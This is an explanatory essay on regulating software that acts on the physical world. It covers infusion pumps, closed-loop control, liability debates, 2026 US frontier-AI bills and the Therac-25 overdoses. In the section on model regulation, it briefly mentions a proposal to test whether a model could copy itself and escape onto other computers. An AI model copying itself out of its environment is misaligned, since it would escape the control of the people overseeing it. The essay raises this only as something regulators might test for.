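# How regulation of software changed once software could act on the physical world

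## What changes when software can act

Most software produces information, such as a total in a spreadsheet or a route on a map, and a person decides what to do with it. Other software doses a patient, brakes a car, flies a drone or buys shares without anyone having to take a further step. Regulators have usually left software that informs largely to contracts and courts and set stricter requirements for software that acts, though they came to that position at different times and by different routes in medicine, road transport, aviation and finance. How to regulate software that acts has become a wider question now that AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, are gaining control of robots, laboratory equipment and payments.

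### From sensor to effect

Software acts on the physical world through sensors and actuators. A sensor measures something, such as blood pressure. Software compares the measurement with a target and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a motor, pump or brake, turns the command into a physical effect. The sensor then measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop when no person makes a decision between the sensor and the actuator. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, also includes the patient in the loop, because the response to the same dose can vary between patients and in one patient over time.

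Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, used much the same chain to define a robot as something that senses, processes and acts. A laptop with a camera does the first two. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but the person holding the controls does the processing. Under Calo's working test, a system acts to the extent that it directly changes its surroundings, and merely providing information in a form people can understand doesn't count.

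A hospital patient who needs a drug delivered into a vein at a steady rate gets it from an infusion pump, a device that pushes fluid into the body at a set speed. Software can be involved in this delivery in three ways.

Software can recommend a dose. It reads the patient's weight and test results and shows a rate on a screen, and a nurse keys that rate into the pump. A wrong rate reaches the patient only if the nurse enters it. Advice of this kind has an effect only if the person reading it acts on it. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, a study of 158 newborns in Iran, dose warnings intercepted errors at a rate of 4.5% when physicians entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did.

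The program sends the infusion rate to the pump, which waits for a nurse to press a button to confirm it. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes a health system in the US Midwest whose pumps receive their settings automatically, but it describes implementation of the technology in US hospitals as generally poor. *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* (Heeney, Bouamrane and colleagues, 2023) quotes a manager at a US hospital who said the order fills in the pump's settings and the nurse clicks "I accept".

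Software can also control a drug pump directly. A sensor tracks the patient's blood pressure, the program recalculates the rate, and the pump changes speed while the nurse is elsewhere. The FDA guidance lists devices that control blood-pressure drugs, anaesthetics, oxygen and insulin in this way.

The arithmetic could be identical in all three cases. Balkin, a legal scholar who wrote a reply to Calo, objected to reasoning about law from a technology's "essential qualities". The pump example partly supports him, because whether the code informs or acts depends on how a hospital connects it and who is present. The FDA has also considered this in what amounts to a human intervention test, which exempts some software from oversight when a competent person reviews its output before it takes effect. Software can also fall between informing and acting. Calo pointed to lane-keeping features in cars,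 some of which only alert the driver while others add resistance to the steering wheel.

### What changes along the way

A closed loop usually acts more often than a person would, and that alone can change the effect of a dosing rule. Evidence that a rule is safe when people apply it may therefore not hold when a controller does. The FDA guidance describes a hypothetical clinical study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour from a fixed table. A controller could apply the same table far more frequently, and the guidance recommends that makers consider whether this changes the effect on the body. Because drugs take time to work, a controller that adds more before it measures a response can overshoot. The guidance therefore also suggests a cap on the total delivered, including the portion to which the body has not yet responded.

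Physical effects are also usually harder to reverse than errors in information. A user can restore a lost file from a backup, and a nurse can correct a wrong figure, but a drug is hard to remove once it is in the bloodstream. There are exceptions, since a leaked medical record can't be made private again and an overheated room cools down.

Software that acts on the physical world can also injure people who don't use it. Someone who installs a word processor has at least clicked through its terms. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of policy on AI in robots and vehicles, gives the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passerby. Neither that passerby nor a pedestrian in front of an automated car has agreed to any terms, so contract law has little to offer them.

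The loss of the person who might catch an error is the hardest of these changes to weigh. A 2009 newsletter, Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Safety*, repeats an Institute of Medicine figure that hospitals catch half of medication errors before they affect the patient, and that nurses make 87% of those catches. If that second-hand figure is right, nurses stop more than four errors in ten. But nurses also make errors. *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, reports that 26–38% of medication errors occur when nurses administer the drug. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a review of observational studies that found error rates of 48% to 53% for intravenous drugs, including timing errors. A closed loop can prevent some of these errors, but it also removes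 the nurse's check.

Requiring a nurse to press a confirmation button does not guarantee that the nurse checks anything. In its guidance, the FDA warns of automation bias, a tendency to believe automated output without verifying it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This was a simulated reading task, and Sánchez classes such evidence as a signal that still needs testing. Even if people often fail to notice when software is wrong, they can evidently still do better with it than without it. In a randomized Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, also covered in the review, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

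A loop can also hide trouble. Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall and the pump compensates with more of the drug. The pressure holds steady, the alarm never sounds, and nobody notices that the patient is getting worse. The FDA guidance describes this problem and recommends that devices show how much they are delivering now and how much they have delivered so far.

Trades and payments are not physical, but they belong in the comparison because a trading program works much like a pump controller. It reads prices, calculates, and sends an order that can take effect in a fraction of a second with no person in between, and the result is hard to undo. By extension, the channel that executes a trade or a payment counts as an actuator. Calo came close to this view when he imagined a room whose software has a line of credit and can order takeout food. He thought it would take "a somewhat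 arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts. Finance also has strong regulators to learn from. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on such things as the strictness of their rules and their enforcement against large companies. The Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators all came in the top 5%, although the scores only suggest which agencies are worth studying. The comparison is limited because money can make good a financial loss but not a death.

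### How the law has treated ordinary software

Hardly any regulator reviews ordinary software, such as a word processor, before it goes on sale. The main instrument for regulating it has been the contract between seller and user. Licences typically supply the program "as is", disclaim responsibility for faults and cap the seller's liability. In many countries, consumer law sets minimum standards that these terms cannot override. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, requires digital content that a trader sells to a consumer to be of satisfactory quality.

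By Calo's account, US courts moved quickly to limit liability when faced with unstable, general-purpose computers running code from many firms. One of their tools was the economic loss doctrine, which bars many tort (civil wrong) claims for purely financial losses. In 1994, a federal appeals court used it to reject a claim against IBM over lost data. Congress went further for internet platforms in 1996, when Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded them from liability for what their users say.

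Calo argues that this leniency was possible because only information was at stake. When faulty software physically injured someone, courts let the suits go ahead. A trading loss, however large, is hard to classify because software that acts can cause it, but under the economic loss doctrine it resembles lost data more than physical injury.

### The tools regulators use

A regulator that wants more than contracts and lawsuits can step in before anyone uses the product. Under approval before use, the maker must obtain clearance or a licence before it sells or operates the product. For example, a US maker of a closed-loop medical device sends the FDA a submission containing its risk analysis and test results, and the type of submission depends on the device's risk. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets a standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. Operator licensing,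 such as a pilot's licence, covers the operator rather than the product. The operator is the person or firm that puts the system to use and is responsible for running it.

Other tools constrain the system while it runs. A limit is a fixed bound on what the software may command. The FDA guidance gives the example of a machine for oxygen and anaesthetic gas whose controller should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the proportion in air. An interlock is a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action even when the software commands it. It is independent of the main software because a limit inside the main program can fail along with the program. A warning is weaker than either. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how smart pumps alert the nurse when a programmed dose falls outside set bounds. But a nurse who hears too many alerts may start to ignore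 them, a problem that *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* calls alert fatigue.

Change control means the rules for deciding which software updates need new testing or approval. It gets harder when an integrator, a firm that connects one company's controller to another company's equipment, depends on parts it didn't make. The FDA guidance advises makers of closed-loop devices to watch for changes in the components they buy. It also warns that a sensor accurate enough on its own may not be accurate enough once a pump acts on its readings.

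The remaining tools deal with faults that earlier checks miss. Incident reporting rules require a firm to tell the regulator about specified accidents or faults within a set time. Reporting depends on good records, so the FDA guidance recommends that devices log each change of mode and each clinician's intervention to help investigators find the cause of a failure. A recall is a formal correction or withdrawal of a defective product, and for software it may be a remote update. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Courts usually decide it after the harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying gives makers a reason to take care beforehand.

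### Rules for the machine, little scrutiny of the code

Cars, aircraft, medical devices and stock exchanges all had rules before they had much software, so the software added to them was already subject to some regulation. But regulators often examined the machine and paid little attention to the code inside it.

Before the 1970s, nurses gave intravenous drugs by gravity and adjusted the drip by hand. Programmable infusion pumps followed, and under medical-device law their makers filed submissions, reported injuries and recalled faulty models. Even so, from 2005 through 2009 FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and firms carried out 87 recalls, according to the agency's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The number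 of reports is not an accident rate, since US hospitals and clinics had some two million pumps, and some of the events came from user error. But software defects were among the most common kinds of problem. A fault called "key bounce" occasionally made a pump register a single zero as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100.

An undated FDA page on pump software explains how such faults could get past a regulator. Oversight had concentrated on the maker's development process and on tests of the whole system. But a sound process gives only indirect insight into the code it produces, and existing methods could comprehensively test only the simplest devices. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. Inspecting the hardware also reveals little about how a machine will behave. Calo observed that a slight change in the code can make one robot act nothing like another built from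 the same parts.

In 2010 the FDA conceded that its case-by-case response to pump failures had been inadequate. It moved to require more design and engineering information before sale. It also offered makers optional static analysis of their code, in which a program searches source code for patterns that suggest errors. The agency took this interest in the code even though a trained user generally still set the pump's rate.

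Perlo and colleagues describe a comparable mismatch in the rules for robots. Existing regulations do not suit highly autonomous robots that keep learning well, because the usual safety tests are hard to apply to them. In the European Union, a robot can fall under both the AI Act and the machinery rules, and Perlo and colleagues find the combined requirements confusing.

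## Four views of how acting software should be governed

When a company connects an AI model to a robot, regulators can examine the model, the robot, the connection between them and the robot's job. Scholars and legislators disagree about where the law should focus. Some want sector regulators, such as the FDA in medicine, to govern each use. Others want a national regulator to check powerful models before anyone connects them to anything. Some legal scholars favour new law for robots, and others think courts can handle most of the problem through liability. People often combine these positions. One proposal now before the US Congress would pair checks on models with liability for what the models do.

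### Regulate the use

People who want to regulate the use of a model argue that rules should apply where software acts, under a regulator who knows the equipment. The same model can draft a hospital's emails, where a mistake wastes someone's time, or set the rate on its infusion pumps, where a mistake can kill. The FDA knows what counts as an overdose and can ask a pump maker to show that its controller avoids one. A regulator who could examine only the model would not know which harm to look for.

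The AI Now Institute, a US research group, studied drug regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and found that the methods of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carry over to AI best "at the level of the application or eventual use case". A drug maker must show that its product is safe and that it is effective against a particular condition, which gives the agency a claim to test and a benefit to weigh against the risks. The developer of a base model, on which other firms build their own products, makes no such claim. Approving the model would mean identifying in advance all the harms it might cause, which AI Now considers potentially intractable. For base models, it suggests looking to how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system.

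Sector regulators have also already begun to oversee AI. "AI is already a regulated technology," AI Now writes, because existing law has no exemption for it. The institute quotes Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who pointed out that the FDA was already approving AI-enabled medical devices and that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, had analysed self-driving car crashes. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market. AI Now thinks companies have the strongest reason to comply before approval, because they can't sell the drug until they do. It found that AI companies faced no equivalent barrier in 2024, when large firms could often budget for fines.

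The argument has two gaps, and AI Now admits the first. An FDA reviewer can't properly judge a pump controller that runs on another company's model without knowing how that company built the model. AI Now therefore wants developers to document their base models, including the training data, but that requirement is itself a rule about the model. The second gap is that an application has to exist before anyone can review it. An AI agent with access to a browser, a bank account and a robot arm has no single application, and its user may keep finding new ones, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible for it.

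### Regulate the model

Supporters of model regulation want regulators to check a general-purpose model before customers connect it to other systems. They argue that if customers can connect one model to anything, a regulator who waits for each connection will always be behind.

In 2017, before today's general-purpose models existed, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms", an early argument for checks of this kind. He argued that criminal law and tort law would be inadequate for regulating complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist agency that could keep some of them off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. In a passage that AI Now quotes, Tutt compared complex drugs to "black-box algorithms" because doctors can often see that a drug works without knowing exactly how, as can users of many algorithms. The FDA had met resistance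 at every stage and established itself by dealing with health crises. Tutt hoped that a regulator of algorithms could learn from that history without repeating it.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues applied the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, in "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023). AI Now quotes their proposal for a government licence to deploy such a model widely "and potentially to develop it as well". They noted that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He suggested testing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

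Altman's example shows how a regulator might check a model without listing its uses, since a model that can escape is a concern whatever its buyers connect it to. But the regulator would learn very little from a pass about whether the model would choose a safe infusion rate, so the FDA would still need to assess that even if the check were good.

Licensing then lost support. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics whom AI Now quotes, called the proposals of that period "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now itself warns that regulatory hurdles in the drug industry have hindered competition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government came to oppose state rules on frontier AI, while support grew for a milder requirement that companies write and publish safety frameworks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*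 (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates another change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. The White House used Executive Order 14409 to set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

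### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a developer must do before release.

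| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Form | Revision of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer must obtain approval | Model must meet federal safety standards |

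Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could include a robot knocking down a pedestrian or an agent emptying someone's account by mistake. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

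The sponsors argue mainly that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before many people start using their most powerful systems. Schiff (2026) makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he says he thinks Congress failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

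The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed the override to new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the bill generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. The federal government would have checked the model and the states would have policed many of its uses, so the two approaches can evidently coexist. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

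Supporters of model checks also disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organization Fathom, backed the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that Congress can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because they don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a blueprint for a similar system, argues that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. It adds that this kind of gate works only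 as well as CAISI can keep up with new releases.

The lack of tests is a problem for anyone who wants approval before release, because a licence means little if the examiner doesn't know what counts as passing. One reasonable reply draws on a point by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, repeated by AI Now, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring approval for AI models might likewise produce the science needed to evaluate them. However, the FDA's reviewers could judge a drug by its effect on a particular disease at a particular dose, and nobody has yet defined the equivalent for a model that can do almost anything.

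All three proposals apply only to advanced models, whatever those models control. They would not cover a small, specialized program that steers a forklift, even if the forklift hit people.

### Write new law for robots

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo argued that the characteristics of robots would make robotics legally "exceptional", meaning that it would force systematic changes in law and legal institutions. Robots combine the free flow of data with the power to do physical harm, and they can accomplish tasks in ways nobody anticipated. People also respond to them as social beings, and soldiers have even risked their own safety to save military robots. Calo expected robots to improve mostly through lower costs and solutions to known technical problems, and thought that even these ordinary robots would unsettle the law.

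Unpredictable behaviour is a particular problem for courts because in negligence cases they generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a warehouse robot works out a faster route for itself and hits a worker on the way. Neither the warehouse nor the maker intended this, and perhaps neither could have foreseen it. In an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *The Law and the Robot*, Calo said that people tend to be legally answerable for what they intend or can foresee, and that he was concerned about injuries for which no one is responsible. Older legal categories can also fail to fit autonomous machines. Calo suggested that an autonomous submarine may not count as a "vessel" with a right of passage through Chinese waters if the United States doesn't keep enough control over it.

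Calo's best-known remedy is a federal robotics commission, which he proposed in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. It would advise the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the aviation regulator on drones, the FDA on robotic medical devices and the Securities and Exchange Commission on high-speed trading. It would not write rules on how people use robots, at least at first. The sector regulators would keep their powers, so in practice the proposal is close to regulating the use. The commission would give them a shared source of expertise, where otherwise each agency would have to learn about similar software separately.

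Meanwhile, legislators were writing new laws for one type of machine at a time. Calo lists statutes enacted by 2013 that authorized autonomous vehicles in Nevada and California and limited the use of drones in Idaho and Illinois.

Balkin thought this approach put too much weight on the technology. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), on the blog Balkinization, he predicts that people will treat robots and AI agents as persons or animals for some purposes and as objects for others, often opportunistically. A company could advertise a delivery robot as a colleague, then call it a product after it runs someone over. By Balkin's reasoning, a statute that defined robots by their present features might soon fail to match how people use them. A law written for physical machines would also miss a software agent that moves money, unless legislators defined acting as broadly as Calo did. Still, Perlo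 and colleagues' finding that existing rules fit autonomous robots poorly gives Calo's view some support.

### Rely on liability

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that many scholars exaggerate how far AI disrupts the law. He compares AI agents across all sectors with ordinary products and concludes that the agents "do not necessitate a fundamental overhaul of tort law", only some targeted changes.

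A common worry is that if nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did, a victim may struggle to prove that it caused the injury. Herbosch answers that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice, where a patient who received the wrong treatment might not have recovered with the right one either. Judges have found ways to decide such cases, and he would extend their solutions to AI.

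Another worry is that defects in AI software don't divide neatly into the kinds that product law recognizes. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc in a soundly designed car. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself that makes the product unsafe. Herbosch proposes to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, because US courts generally make a manufacturer pay for that kind of defect even if it took reasonable care.

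Herbosch does see difficulties with complex, opaque systems and with systems that mostly benefit people other than their makers and users. A car that brakes well protects pedestrians as well as its owner. A maker that had to pay for every injury its cars caused, but earned nothing for the injuries they prevented, might sell fewer cars than would be best for everyone.

A court also has an advantage over a licensing agency because it doesn't need to predict every harm. It can examine a single case, such as one patient's pump and the records from one night. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, builds on this advantage but keeps a role for regulators. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes her argument. The FDA's traditional system would require a new submission for each modification, which suits adaptive AI badly.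 The agency has therefore been moving towards surveillance after products go on sale. Sharkey thinks that rules written too early could stifle innovation, and that product liability can deter carelessness while regulators learn. She also calls lawsuits "information-forcing" because they press manufacturers to deal with risks that emerge only in use.

US law currently limits such suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court barred most product liability claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most rigorous review. Sharkey would allow a claim based on evidence of a risk that the agency had not weighed when it approved the device. Under this rule, if the FDA had considered the danger that a slow sensor might cause a pump to overdose patients, and approved the pump anyway, a suit over that danger would fail. But a suit could proceed over a new fault that appeared only when hospitals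 connected the pump to another firm's software.

Insurers could also add pressure by charging more for risky systems or refusing to cover them. AI Now describes how doctors and health insurers provide a second line of defence when the FDA's review has been too weak, by declining to recommend or pay for a drug. It considers the equivalent for AI immature. It also regards liability and causation as significantly harder to establish for AI than Herbosch does, partly because a finished product may contain components from many firms. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to back a regulator's other rules with consequences. But it complains that the blueprint it reviewed states this as a single principle and leaves someone else to write a workable standard.

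Herbosch's optimistic argument covers only "weak" AI, which performs specific, targeted tasks. He set aside human-like general intelligence as hypothetical. An agent that can switch from paying invoices to running a robot does not fit comfortably into the category of weak AI, even if it falls short of general intelligence.

### Six questions that divide the views

1. Is the absence of a person the right trigger for stricter rules? A human intervention test assumes that it is. The proposals in Congress look to how advanced the model is, so they would cover some models that only give advice.

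2. Should regulators check software before use or correct it afterwards? AI Now finds that the FDA loses much of its power once a drug is on sale. Sharkey doubts that regulators can write good rules before they know the risks.

3. Whom should the rules bind? They can bind the operator through a licence, the maker through duties before and after sale, or the machine through required equipment such as an interlock. The three proposals in Congress concentrate on the developer of the model, who may know nothing about the robot that an integrator connects to it.

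4. If nobody can verify the software, are limits on the channel enough? The channel is the route from a command to its effect, such as the line to a pump's motor or the connection to a stock exchange. A cap on the dose or the size of an order works even when the software behind it is a mystery. But a long series of permitted actions can still add up to harm.

5. Is liability enough? Tutt expected tort law to fail against complex algorithms, while Herbosch thinks it needs only refinement. Much depends on whether injured people can find a defendant, prove what caused the injury and collect the money.

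6. Do lessons from single-purpose machines carry over to general-purpose agents? An infusion pump does one job, so its maker at least knows what to test before sale. An agent's user can give it a job that its developer never thought to test.

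## Medical devices: the line between advice and action

The history of medical devices offers some evidence on whether rules should be stricter when software acts without a person involved. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses after its maker moved safety functions from hardware into software. In September 1987 the FDA drafted a policy that exempted software from oversight if a competent person could intervene before it affected a patient. Congress replaced that test with four criteria in 2016, and the FDA loosened its interpretation of them in January 2026.

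### The Therac-25 accidents

A medical linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, the machine uses magnets to spread the beam to a safe level. For deeper tissue, it fires a beam with about 100 times the current into a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evens out the X-rays and absorbs much of their strength. In the Therac-25, a rotating turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used with an ordinary light to line up the patient. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could give the patient many times the intended dose.

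The maker, the Canadian state-owned company AECL, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were versions of older machines that could run without a computer, and they kept those machines' hardware interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL designed the new model around its computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards, so software now checked the turntable. One programmer had written the code over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and left very little documentation. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors but still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

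AECL installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six patients received overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
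| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer that November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
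| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

Both Tyler accidents began with a typing mistake. The operator entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but a programming error made it stop checking for edits early in that period. If she finished the correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new entry and one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part left the beam at its X-ray settings, and the software did not check that the beam and turntable matched.

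The second Yakima accident had a different cause. While waiting for a treatment to be ready, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied a single byte of memory, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, while the turntable was still at the mirror, and the full beam came on. Nobody can establish which faults caused the other three accidents, though an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as this one.

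AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. When a physicist in Marietta asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, the company's engineers took three days to answer that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima believed this, which is partly why they didn't suspect the machine when a patient developed a striped burn. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In Tyler, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff said they knew of no other overexposures, although the patient from Marietta had sued the company four months earlier.

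After the second accident in Tyler, the physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce the error whenever they wanted. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager explained how fast to type.

The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same editing fault. According to Leveson and Turner, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students' unusual keyboard mistakes triggered the fault, but separate circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed two patients in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The machines differed in other ways, but this is about as clean a comparison as one could expect outside a laboratory.

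### Why the FDA asked for hardware

The FDA had not examined the Therac-25 closely before AECL sold it, and had required only a premarket notification, in which a firm shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, Fu (2011) questions whether this comparison makes sense when a new product does in software what an older one did in hardware, because the two fail differently. A nail that is slightly too long still works, but a small programming or typing error can multiply a dose. Fu gives the example of a drug pump that someone set to an interval of 20 minutes instead of 20 hours. The patient received the drug at 60 times the intended rate and died.

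The FDA also learned of the accidents late. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals didn't have to until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government audit found that the agency knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

In April 1986 AECL sent users a letter with a temporary remedy for the Tyler fault, which was to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. It declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it, then spent months asking for details. When the FDA asked for a software test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed because it had tested hardware and software together over many years.

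AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts of AECL's plan when the second Yakima accident revealed a new fault. AECL again offered a simple change to the code. On 3 February 1987, after talks with the FDA and users, it also announced a hardware interlock on the turntable and a single-pulse shutdown, a circuit that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. A week later the FDA told AECL that its plan must include the interlock and that hospitals should stop routine treatment until AECL had completed an approved plan. In an internal memo of 18 February, the director of the FDA's radiological products division wrote that the agency's device centre could not possibly find every way the software might fail. Even if the new correction worked, he was not convinced that the software was free of other serious faults.

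The interlock and the shutdown circuit work without anyone having to understand the code. An engineer who can't list every way a program might go wrong can still build a circuit that prevents a strong beam when the turntable is in the wrong place. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe. A consultant later inspected the code and found no errors in the functions that spread the beam and select its energy. The code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL added independent interlocks for both functions.

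Others had reached this conclusion well before the FDA. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985. The Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November, before four of the six accidents, but AECL didn't install it. A clinic in Vancouver had also added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

The accidents give little support to a rule based on whether a person is present, because an operator ran every treatment. A person who relies on false readings to confirm a command adds little protection. In Tyler, the screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and that the beam was ready, so the operator pressed a key to begin. The first patient received his overdose in less than a second. The radiation then overwhelmed the sensors that measured it, so the console showed far too low a dose, and she pressed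 another key to continue. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. She was also used to harmless error messages. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Leveson and Turner argue that operators can't be expected to verify software unless they have some way to detect its errors.

### Competent human intervention

In September 1987 the FDA issued a draft policy that exempted computer products if they allowed "competent human intervention" before they had any effect on a patient's health. A program that suggested diagnoses to a doctor could therefore go unregulated, because the doctor could reject them.

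The timing alone doesn't show that the Therac-25 accidents led to the policy. AECL submitted its final plan in July 1987, the recommendation against routine use lasted until August, and the policy followed a month later. In the final part of their account, Leveson and Turner write that the FDA extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software after the accidents, but they don't mention this policy. The draft also dealt with which computer products should count as medical devices, and nobody doubted that a radiation machine was one. Its test exempted software because a person could intervene, which would have been an odd response to accidents in which a person was at the controls. The accidents may still have made the agency more alert to software in general.

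The FDA treated software that controlled machines separately. In 1991 it issued guidance for staff reviewing computer-controlled devices, according to a notice announcing the draft of its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996). The 1991 guidance is closer to the problems of the Therac-25 because it concerned machines the FDA already regulated.

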